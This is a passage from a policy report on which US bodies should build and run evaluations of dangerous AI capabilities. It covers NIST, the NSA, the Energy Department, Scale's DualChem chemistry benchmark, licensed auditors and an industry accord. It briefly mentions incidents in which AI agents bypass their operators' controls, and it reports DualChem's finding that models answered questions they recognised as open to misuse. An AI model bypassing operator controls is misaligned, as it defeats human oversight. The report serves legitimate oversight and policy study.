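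The road map sets out four phases. In the first, NIST will accept a very limited number of new tests and models while it learns to work with outside partners. In the second, it will accept a small number more to widen the range of tasks and scoring methods. The third expands to large numbers of both, and the fourth continues that growth and adapts the programme to new needs. NIST queues models in the order they arrive. It hopes eventually to host hundreds of fully automated tests, but gives no dates because the scope and timing of each phase depend on its capacity and on how many partners take part.

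AITE launched with three tests and results from one model, an open-source system from autumn 2025 that NIST lists only as "Example Model 1". This shows how the design works, but not whether NIST can keep up with frontier models. NIST warns that, with so few tasks, a model's results should not be expected to carry over to new tasks.

### What dangerous-capability tests would require

AITE separates writing a test from storing and running it, which could suit weapons testing. An Energy Department laboratory could write questions that require specialist knowledge, deposit them with NIST and get scores back. NIST would make sure that every company took the same test under the same rules.

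The largest obstacle is security. NIST protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for material that is sensitive but not classified. The programme is not meant to handle anything more sensitive, even in its final form. A private set of biology questions written without classified sources might fit within that limit, but questions based on intelligence or weapons design would not. To hold those, NIST would need cleared staff, secure rooms and classified computers, or a partner that has them.

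Public results would be another problem. Researchers can use a ranking of models by skill with quantum dots to choose a tool, but attackers could use a ranking by skill at cyberattacks in the same way. NIST would need to share detailed results only with the developer and the relevant agencies. It would also need stricter rules on who can take part, because AITE is open to anyone who accepts its terms. A hostile developer could submit successive versions of a model and use the scores to learn which changes made it more dangerous, without seeing the test questions. Vetting participants and capping submissions would reduce that risk.

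The queue would also have to change, because a model close to release can't wait behind dozens of others. A voluntary programme can't test a model whose developer declines to take part. Cyber ranges would fit poorly with NIST's aim of full automation, because staff have to contain them and read the transcripts.

CAISSI has some of what AITE lacks, including agreements that cover unreleased models, access to versions with safeguards removed, and permission to test in classified settings. Combining AITE's custody of hidden data with CAISSI's access to models therefore looks more realistic than expanding AITE alone. But the result would be much less open than the present programme, and openness is part of the reason for choosing a civilian agency.

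### Objections and replies

The Commerce Department's purpose is to create the conditions for economic growth, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers fear this could conflict with the centre's priority of safety. A department that promotes American companies might prefer tests that make their products look good, or might delay bad news. Supporters of the current arrangement can reply that NIST's own mission is measurement, and that Commerce was willing to restrict Anthropic's models even though this hurt an American company. The restrictions show that Commerce doesn't always put growth first, but the halt on publication suggests that the centre could not publish an embarrassing result against the department's wishes.

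NIST also lacks the classified knowledge of threats that some tests need. Budd, who supports the centre, acknowledged the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked the White House to let the centre and the NSA work together. The usual answer is to borrow expertise from other agencies, as CAISI already does through the TRAINS Taskforce. Obernolte's bill would require the centre's director to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security secretaries and the intelligence agencies. OpenAI wants policymakers to go further by directing agencies to make staff and data available to the centre immediately, and by securing it access to classified computing. Borrowing can work well for reviewing questions or interpreting results, but it is less reliable for a test that needs replacing every few months, because the lending agency can recall its experts when it has more urgent work.

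The centre's record in 2026 is harder to defend. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral role in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay, then approve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In the Anthropic case, Fall reportedly received a technical briefing and later held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

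The White House also directly asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with the models in question list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

The centre may have been left out partly because of how the White House made decisions, rather than because of where it sits. None of the officials Politico named in the first discussions of Mythos came from the NSA or the Energy Department, so a testing centre in either might have fared no better. AISI, like the centre, has no regulatory powers, yet Transformer judged it more influential within its own government. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to leave out by giving its director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and a direct route to the National Security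 Council, though officials could still ignore its findings.

The final objection is that neither the government nor the companies have to act on the centre's findings. Supporters of a pure measurement agency partly intend this, because companies cooperate more readily with a tester that can't punish them. The arrangement makes sense only if another body has a duty to act on the results, and at present none does. OpenAI proposes mandatory testing and disclosure, which would rely on public pressure and legal liability. Anthropic proposes a government veto over releases, which would give the results real force. But if the same agency both ran the test and used the veto, the case for its neutrality would be weaker. Congress could avoid that conflict by leaving the test with NIST and giving the veto to another body.

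### Proposals to move the centre

Some proposals would keep CAISSI in the Commerce Department but take it out of NIST. One is the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, written by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would also have the centre license the private organisations that audit AI developers, which would make it more like a regulator than a measurement agency. NIST would still be involved in testing through a programme shared with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI proposes a smaller change, in which the centre's director would report directly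 to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet-level official.

Obernolte's narrower bill, which the committee approved, would leave the centre in NIST for now. His June draft allows but does not require the Commerce Secretary to study moving the centre elsewhere in the department.

Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State, or War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Energy has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and it would do the most to fix the centre's lack of classified knowledge. State would add little to test building, although its diplomatic experience could help with sharing tests abroad. War understands military uses of AI, and a move there would bring the centre closer to military users, but it might make companies and foreign partners more wary of the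 centre. None of these moves would oblige anyone to act on the centre's findings, and each would interrupt the work of a small staff that must keep replacing its tests. Transformer did not expect the centre to leave NIST soon.

Control has been shifting toward the White House without a change in the law. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre, according to a report relayed by CNA. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the later plan to move three of the centre's senior officials. The Associated Press reported that some critics feared closer control could politicise decisions and tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Closer control could also give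 the centre the influence it lacked in the Mythos and GPT-5.6 decisions, but a tester that reports to the officials who decide on releases is harder to present as a neutral third party.

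## The case for security and energy agencies

NIST can keep a test hidden, but it doesn't hold the secrets that some tests need. The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, holds many of the secrets about computer attacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American arsenal, holds those about nuclear weapons. The case for these agencies is that people who work with the secrets every day should write the tests themselves, instead of occasionally advising another agency's staff.

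### What classified knowledge adds

A hacking test can't be more realistic than its target. AISI's Zero Energy imitated an invented company and had no defenders watching the network. The NSA knows how real military networks work and how foreign states attack them. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency was testing versions of Anthropic's Mythos on the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A test drawn from such work could measure a model against systems in real use. It would also resist contamination, because a flaw that only the NSA knows is unlikely to appear in training data.

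The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons, because US law limits access to much of the knowledge needed to grade a model's answers. Anthropic said it was working with the NNSA because this information is so sensitive that a private company would struggle to assess the risk alone. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for such tests in a statement to Axios (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

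Classified questions also can't pass through a developer's ordinary servers, so the developer must either hand over a copy of the model or agree with the government on a secure place to run it. Agencies that already have classified computers and cleared staff can provide that place.

The idea has support in both parties. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May 2026 that it would be "insane" for the NSA to lack access to the most capable hacking tools. But Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that he wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too. Some national security officials went further and argued that intelligence agencies, not civilian standards bodies, must evaluate models with offensive cyber abilities before release, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with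 itself*. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies, but Commerce officials resisted.

Supporters can also argue that the security and energy agencies are more stable. CAISI gets $10 million a year, and in April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of starting, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The NSA and the NNSA are much older and larger, and both would exist without AI testing. But they too are short of some of what testing requires. In June the president ordered a plan to give national security agencies adequate access to advanced computing, and told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists. Their clear advantages are clearances, secure premises and knowledge of threats.

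### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave security agencies the leading role in cyber testing on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of his order sets a 60-day deadline for a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for access to models, and assigns the work as follows:

| Task | Who is responsible | Who is consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and maintain the benchmarking process, and design the access framework | The Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War through the NSA director, and the Homeland Security Secretary through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The White House chief of staff through the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary through the NIST director |
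| Make the determination on covered frontier models | The NSA director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the War Department |

NIST therefore has a say in building the benchmark but isn't among the agencies listed for the final determination. The order doesn't mention CAISI or the Energy Department, although the three lead departments may bring in "other agencies, as appropriate".

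Clause (a) creates the benchmark and the threshold. It requires the three departments to "maintain" the benchmark but sets no schedule for replacing old tests or revising the threshold, and it covers only cyber capabilities. The NSA director's exact power is somewhat unclear. The departments are to determine the threshold for designating a model, but "such a determination" then belongs to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both and proposes outside assessors as a check.

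The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that a company that declines to join the programme cannot refuse the label.

Under clause (b), developers can choose to ask whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. They can also help the government select those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release.

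An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump called off its signing in May because he feared it would slow American companies. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the shorter 30-day period would let companies comply without delaying releases. Testers can run a cyber range many times in 30 days, but building one takes far longer, so the benchmark must be ready before the model arrives.

Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release, so a company can refuse access and still release its model. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that if most developers join, the voluntary terms could become an expected standard of care, and companies that stay out could face informal pressure.

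The order contains no new money, and Section 5 makes the whole order subject to available appropriations, so the agencies must pay for the benchmark from existing funds. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would get and which organisations should do the technical work. Responsibility is unclear even in the service's own list of tasks, which puts the NSA first for the benchmark and the Treasury first for the access framework, although the order gives both jobs to the same three departments. The service also warned that the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

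The White House announced in August that the framework was finished but kept its contents secret, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Late that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said his agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One noted that his remarks didn't establish that companies had begun providing models through the programme. The White House had told developers that it would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The NSA can download those models without an agreement, but only after their release, which is too late for a warning to delay it.

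### The 2024 division of testing

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, divided testing by type of risk and by whether the work was classified.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Computer attacks | AI Safety Institute | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA |
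| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute were to write a joint roadmap; Energy was to start a pilot project |
| Models acting autonomously | AI Safety Institute | None assigned |

The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, also coordinated the system. Other agencies had to send it their results within 30 days, subject to protections for classified information. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer. Companies therefore had one main contact in government, and the institute could see results from every field.

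The memorandum was most detailed on nuclear tests. It told the Energy Department to build facilities for classified and unclassified work, update its automated tests regularly and provide a way for human experts to probe models. The NNSA had to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make them more capable. The department also had to report to the president each year on its findings, any corrective action needed and whether its methods were good enough. These duties amount to a maintenance programme, which the 2026 order doesn't provide for its cyber benchmark.

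Three days after signing that order, Trump cancelled the 2024 arrangement. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. An accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

The published text of NSPM-11 doesn't divide dangerous-capability testing among agencies again. It is mainly about getting advanced AI into military and intelligence work quickly. It orders some related work, including standard methods for testing AI in national security, which the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit within 120 days. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and for joint exercises in which agencies and willing companies attack AI systems to find weaknesses.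 But these provisions mostly concern whether the government can rely on the AI it uses, rather than whether a commercial model could help someone build a weapon.

NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, which could contain a new division of work. Publicly, only cyber testing has a clear replacement, under Executive Order 14409. The cancellation removes the presidential instructions to keep nuclear tests up to date, report on them annually and share results with CAISSI. It doesn't forbid the Energy Department from testing models, since NSPM-11 leaves each agency's legal authority intact. CAISSI is still industry's main contact for testing, but NIST says it has that role at the direction of the Commerce Secretary, who could change it.

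### A mandatory programme at the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would give the Department of Energy a much stronger role. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would require the department to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

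The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its developer would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over the code, training data, model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and details of how it was built. Nobody could release a covered system, even as open source, or sell access to it without complying. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

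To comply with the ban, a developer has to participate and supply what the department requests, but its model doesn't have to reach any particular result. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks, but the bill wouldn't let it block a release because of the test results. The department would use the results to advise Congress. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, and then update the plan every year. The options the bill lists for study include licensing and nationalisation.

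Unlike the executive order, S. 2938 would solve the problem of access, because no developer above the threshold could opt out. Because the threshold is based on computing power, a company would also know in advance whether the law applies, which it couldn't know under a secret benchmark. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A developer with more efficient methods could train a model skilled at hacking below the threshold, and a model above it might pose little risk. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass it into law before it took effect.

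The bill doesn't authorise any money either, and it assigns the Department of Energy subjects far from its expertise. Besides weapons and attacks on infrastructure, the department would collect data on threats to civil liberties, economic competition and jobs. The NNSA's knowledge of nuclear weapons would not help with jobs or civil liberties, yet in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, both senators listed these among their reasons for the bill.

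### The nuclear agency's record

The best-known example of Energy Department testing is the NNSA's work with Anthropic. In April 2024 they began assessing whether Anthropic's models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. NNSA experts spent a year red-teaming the models (trying to get harmful material out of them) and used what they learned to list warning signs in users' conversations, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports. Anthropic, the NNSA and the department's national laboratories then used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts nuclear conversations into harmless and concerning ones.

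Secrecy made the classifier hard to check. The NNSA couldn't share some of its information, and Anthropic didn't want to expose its users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial test cases, and the NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged such cases correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 artificial prompts and an accuracy of 96%, which would mean about a dozen mistakes. By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited share of its traffic.

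This work shows that a weapons agency can cooperate with an AI company for more than a year and produce something useful. It also gives some support to the civilian model, because the NNSA put part of its knowledge into a form that outsiders could use. It might be able to do the same for some of CAISI's tests. But the classifier is a safeguard, and its accuracy doesn't show how much a model knows about building weapons. A partnership with one willing company also doesn't show that the NNSA could test every frontier model in the 30 days that the 2024 memorandum allowed.

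Other Energy Department laboratories contribute through CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce. In August 2026 NIST signed an agreement with the department's Office of Science to advance AI work under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for AI in research. The Office of Science is separate from the NNSA, so the agreement doesn't replace the nuclear duties in the 2024 memorandum. The department's tasks under Biden's 2023 executive order lapsed when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

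### Too much focus on cyberattacks

An arrangement built around the NSA leaves a gap because, as Uren (2026) points out in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, chemical and biological weapons are not the agency's speciality. He supports involving intelligence agencies in testing but argues that they should not be in charge of it, because no single agency has all the expertise needed.

Supporters could answer by assigning the tests for each type of weapon to the agency that knows it best, as the 2024 memorandum did. That would preserve their main argument, but someone would still have to coordinate the agencies and combine their results. A centre under the Director of National Intelligence could do this. The current director, Jay Clayton, gained a coordinating role in October 2026, when Trump chose him to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence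 director Jay Clayton* (2026). But its announced job, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), is to coordinate policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, not to test models.

Testing led by security agencies also leaves a gap on civilian harms. The 2024 memorandum allowed unclassified testing to cover discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service sees Executive Order 14409 as part of a shift away from such concerns and towards security. This is a stronger argument against letting a security agency decide what the government tests than against letting the NSA run a hacking test, which doesn't need to measure discrimination.

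Cyberattacks themselves also cause some civilian harm. Tech Policy Press warns that security staff at companies running essential services won't know the test results, and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. The order does tell CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organizations could benefit from the tools without seeing the test results, but they would find it harder to judge how urgently they need the tools.

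### A tester that also attacks

The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it has its own use for the abilities it measures. If a test reveals a new software flaw, the agency has reason to disclose it to protect American networks, but also to keep it secret for use abroad. NSPM-11 adds to this conflict by directing national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". An agency that wants to use a model may be reluctant to report a result that would hold it back. The Energy Department would have a milder conflict, because NSPM-11 also directs it to work with companies on applying AI to national security.

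People who attack networks for a living are the best judges of whether a model can do it, so tests would be worse without them. Semafor's *View* argues that early knowledge of a model's offensive and defensive uses is valuable to the government and worth keeping private. The order also gives developers some protection by limiting how the government may use and disclose what it receives. For newly found flaws, it creates a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, which consults the NSA but doesn't report to it. How well these measures protect anyone depends on terms that the White House hasn't published.

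Companies may still hesitate to hand their models to the NSA. The agency belongs to the War Department, which declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on military uses of its models. The NSA now decides whether Anthropic's models count as covered frontier models. Foreign developers have even more reason for caution because, as Ropes & Gray notes, handing a model to an American spy agency could raise security concerns in their home countries.

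### Two centres testing the same models

CAISI already runs its own cyber tests, and the NSA's benchmark measures some of the same abilities, possibly in the same weeks before a release. Having both could be useful if their builders compared results, because a large gap between the scores would prompt them to look for an error or a leaked question. If they don't compare results, developers have to arrange access twice and may get conflicting answers.

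CAISSI, the NSA's AI security centre and CISA have jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Sharing test results is harder than publishing joint guidance, since it may reveal what the NSA can detect or exploit. The Office of Senator Budd has asked CAISSI and the NSA to work together, but the request does not require them to share anything. The president could restore the 30-day rule from 2024 without moving any tests to another agency, provided that CAISSI had enough cleared staff to read the results.

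## The case for tests built outside government

Some proposals would have companies, non-profits and research centres build the tests, instead of government employees at CAISSI or the NSA. The government would commission the tests, license the organisations that run them, or check those organisations' work.

### Why look outside

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource, and finds that this expertise is increasingly concentrated in the private sector. Government testers already draw on it, as AISI did when it built Zero Energy with a security firm. Pay is one obstacle to hiring such people into government. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House draft bill would let CAISSI hire "critical technical experts" above the usual federal salary limits.

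Contracts also suit work that comes in bursts. Building a new test takes a team of chemists or network engineers for some months, and far fewer afterwards. A contractor can supply that team at once, while an agency has to recruit people one by one into permanent posts. The advantage shrinks if tests need replacing every six months, because the agency then always needs a team building new ones.

Several builders are also harder to disable than one. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. Some outside evaluators, by contrast, publish their full reports on their own websites, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A White House that wanted to silence them would have to act against each one separately. Federation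 of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that Congress should put neutral testing in private hands under public oversight because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

### DualChem

The clearest American example of joint development is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released on 28 October 2026. Scale sells evaluation services to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that joint development works.

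The partnership began in February 2025, when CAISSI chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, as FedScoop reported. They signed a research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory and a company do research together. They would write the tests jointly. Developers could volunteer a model, have Scale test it once and share the results with safety institutes in several countries. Scale AI argued in its announcement that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing operations of their own, which would probably fail to keep up with demand.

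That announcement suggested mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, but the government later chose chemistry. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that it did so after the company asked which area of national security to start with. Specialists from CAISSI and other parts of the government then helped define the scope and the categories of question.

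DualChem has 600 questions on laboratory chemistry, covering molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and the handling of information. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Each question is deliberately ambiguous, so it could come from a graduate student trying to rescue an experiment or from someone trying to make something harmful.

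Scale ran the questions on more than 30 frontier models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models averaged about 50% and the best reached about 67%. To measure uplift, Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one. The gain is large, but the tasks cover chemistry with many uses, and the result doesn't show that the participants could make a weapon. With a model, they scored about as well as the average model did alone, so part of the gain may come from passing on the model's answers.

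The other findings concern safeguards. Models often identified a question as open to harmful use but answered it anyway. When Scale asked them to rate the severity of the potential misuse, their answers agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These results are harder to interpret than the accuracy scores because a legitimate chemist could ask any of these questions, and a model that refused them all would be safer in one sense but much less useful.

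The weak point is custody of the test questions. Fenkell said the data are held out, meaning no model has seen them, but Scale didn't name the custodian in its announcement. Scale must have had the questions to score the models. It also prepares data for training AI systems, and Meta, a frontier developer, agreed in June 2025 to buy 49% of the company. Scale would therefore need to keep the questions from both its training-data business and its largest investor. Testing a commercial model also normally sends the questions to the developer's servers, so secrecy depends partly on what data each developer keeps.

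DualChem also does little to support the claim that contracts are faster. Its release came twenty months after the agreement, while Zero Energy took five months to build. The comparison is rough, because the partners may have spent much of the twenty months on other things, such as choosing a subject. Fenkell said Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields, and a second benchmark would be a better test of speed than the first.

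Another joint project involves the companies under test even more closely in building the tests. Under a May 2026 agreement, Microsoft is to work with CAISSI's scientists to build shared datasets and workflows for assessing advanced models, according to Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests*. Microsoft's engineers know where current tests fail, but a test that a developer helped write can't serve as a held-out test of that developer's own models.

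### Research centres that work for the government

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a non-profit laboratory or institute that works mainly for a sponsoring agency. It isn't part of the civil service, so it can hire on different terms. It also doesn't depend on fees from AI developers, because its agreement with the sponsor restricts outside work.

The Federation of American Scientists wants such centres to check the classified cyber testing under Executive Order 14409. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Even competent testers make mistakes, as the router error in Zero Energy showed. AISI could tell the public about that error, but one in a classified benchmark could remain for years.

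Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate qualified centres as assessors. The federation names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have contracts with the department, secure buildings and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme for approving the security of cloud services for federal use, in which outside assessors examine a service and government officials decide whether to authorise it.

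The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA belongs to the department that sponsors them, so a centre that found fault with the benchmark would be criticising part of its main customer. This conflict matters more for a dispute over where to set the threshold than for a broken scoring rule, which the NSA would presumably want to fix. The federation accepts that the extra step would also take time. The delay would be small if the centres reviewed the benchmark before any model arrived, but awkward if they had to repeat each assessment within the 30 days the order allows.

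Research centres could also write tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) for the Commerce Department, which would develop evaluation methods and benchmarks and could recruit from the same pool of people as industry. CAISI would then have a permanent test builder that knows its needs and doesn't sell services to the companies it tests. The four defence centres already exist, so they could start sooner.

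### Licensed verifiers

Another group of proposals would create a private market in AI assessment and let the government decide who may take part. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISSI would license assessors called independent verification organisations. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one and give it enough access to company material to do its work. The verifier would report to CAISSI on whether the developer followed its own published safety framework and whether that framework was adequate.

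This is an audit, which differs from building an evaluation set. A company could pass the compliance part by running every test it had promised, even if those tests had become too easy for its models. Only the judgement about adequacy would require the verifier to check whether the tests were still hard enough, and that would take expertise.

The sponsors divided their draft into separate bills and put the rules on verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. In the meantime, California passed its own scheme.

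| Scheme | Who must hire a verifier | Who approves verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Great American AI Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | CAISSI |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | The Commerce Department, through a new under secretary |
| California's SB 813 | Nobody | The state's Government Operations Agency |

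The FRONTIER Act would require an annual independent audit for a wider group of large developers, but only the very largest would need a licensed verifier for continuing assessment. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, supports national rules but warns that a handful of licensed firms could become a bottleneck that rich companies survive and new ones don't. The bill partly addresses this by requiring Congress's audit office to examine the market each year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative who co-chairs House work on the subject, prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models and thinks private audits are not enough on their own. In September, Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

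California's governor signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws will have to register, while the credential for verifiers is voluntary. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or take a job if a financial interest would reasonably impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Developers don't have to buy an audit, but having one can reduce their legal liability. The laws set deadlines of 2028 for the credential and 2029 for registration, but nine days after signing them, the governor ordered the state to move some of their deadlines forward by about a year.

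### Europe's mix of contractors and legal powers

The European Union also buys expertise from outside, but its AI Office doesn't need a developer's consent to evaluate a model. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a serious risk, appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and demand access to the model through the developer's interface or to its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In June the EU appointed 60 independent experts whom the Office can call on (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

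The Commission started buying tests before these powers took effect. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9.1 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six lots:

| Lots | Subject |
|---|---|
| One lot each | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control over AI; computer attacks; harmful manipulation; wider risks to society |
| One lot | Software for running tests on AI agents |

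For each of the five risks, the contractor's job includes modelling how the harm could come about and building tools to test for it. Splitting the work by risk lets the Commission hire weapons specialists for one lot and security engineers for another, and a failed contract in one field leaves the others intact. Using the illustrative upkeep figures given earlier, five tests that each last a year would cost about $3.1 million annually, so the whole budget, which is modest, would maintain a portfolio of that size for roughly three years.

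The European design separates the job of building a test from that of getting access to the model, while American proposals tend to combine them. The Commission can demand access, so a contractor can build the test without negotiating with the developer. American outside evaluators usually have to arrange both themselves. But the European arrangement applies only to evaluations that the Commission itself decides to carry out. The AI Act recommends that large developers hire outside evaluators for their own assessments but, according to NPR, doesn't require it.

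### Companies testing themselves

The White House has leaned towards leaving even more of the work to developers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a one-page accord. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
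2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the system.

Companies can test a model repeatedly while it is still in training, with full access and their own computing power, and can delay a release as soon as a result looks bad. No outsider could easily do the same. A government tester that receives a finished model for 30 days may learn of a danger only after the company has planned the model's launch.

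Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing" and the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves room for later laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the same meeting that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or testing method. Participating companies are supposed to meet regularly and set standards themselves. Until those standards exist, each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The external auditor's task is also fairly narrow, because checking whether a company's monitoring works doesn't require measuring what the model could do for an attacker. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement, but in November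 the Associated Press reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. In the same report, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing still has if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire their own evaluators.

### Who pays, and who controls access

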